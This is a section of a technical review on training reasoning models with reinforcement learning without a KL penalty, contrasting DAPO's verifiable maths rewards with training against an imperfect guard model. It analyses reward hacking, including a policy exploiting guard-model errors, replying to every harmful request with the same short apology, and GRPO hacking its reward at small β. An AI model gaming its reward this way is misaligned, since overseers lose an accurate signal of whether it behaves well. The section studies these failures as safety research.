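### Reasoning models trained without the penalty

While safety researchers were adjusting their rewards, several groups training reasoning models dropped the KL penalty. The most influential example is *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its stated reason is that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so the penalty is unnecessary. *UloRL* (2025) followed *DAPO*, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports main experiments with the penalty switched off in both the reward and the loss.

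With DAPO, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's earlier run on the same base model, in half as many training steps. A plain GRPO run reached 30%. To explain the difference, the researchers added their improvements one at a time, but they did not measure the effect of removing the KL penalty. The result therefore shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but does not show whether removing it helped.

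Two other comparisons suggest that dropping the penalty has drawbacks even on such tasks. *APO* (2025) trained a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and did better on mathematical questions for most of the run, but its score later began to fall while the penalised model's kept rising. The penalised model was also better on general tests throughout. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that GRPO tended towards reward hacking when β was small. In DAPO with only two samples per group, training without the penalty gave poor accuracy and unusually short answers.

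DAPO's success without a KL penalty does not justify dropping the penalty when training against a guard model, because DAPO also removed the fallible scorer. It rewards a correct final answer with 1 and anything else with −1, and the stated reason for avoiding a reward model is reward hacking. To make the checking reliable, the researchers used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asked for a + b + c. A high reward therefore almost always means a right answer, however far the policy moves from the base model.

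A guard model is much less accurate. The guard used to train Qwen3-4B had an average F1 score of 83.7 on seven English sets of labelled replies, and as low as 69.8 on one of them. Some of that error reflects differences between the sets in what counts as unsafe. A policy can exploit the rest, and exploiting common errors incurs little KL penalty. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective limits how far the policy can move to find such errors.

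Even a perfectly accurate guard would reward the same short apology in reply to every harmful request. This is another difference from an answer checker, where a policy has to work on each of 17,000 mathematics problems to earn its reward because no single reply solves them all.

A correct answer does not guarantee readable text either. DAPO reports that very long outputs often contained gibberish and repeated words, and changes how the loss weights long outputs to address this. It also lowers the reward for replies near the length limit. People read a rewriter's output directly, so they would see such faults.
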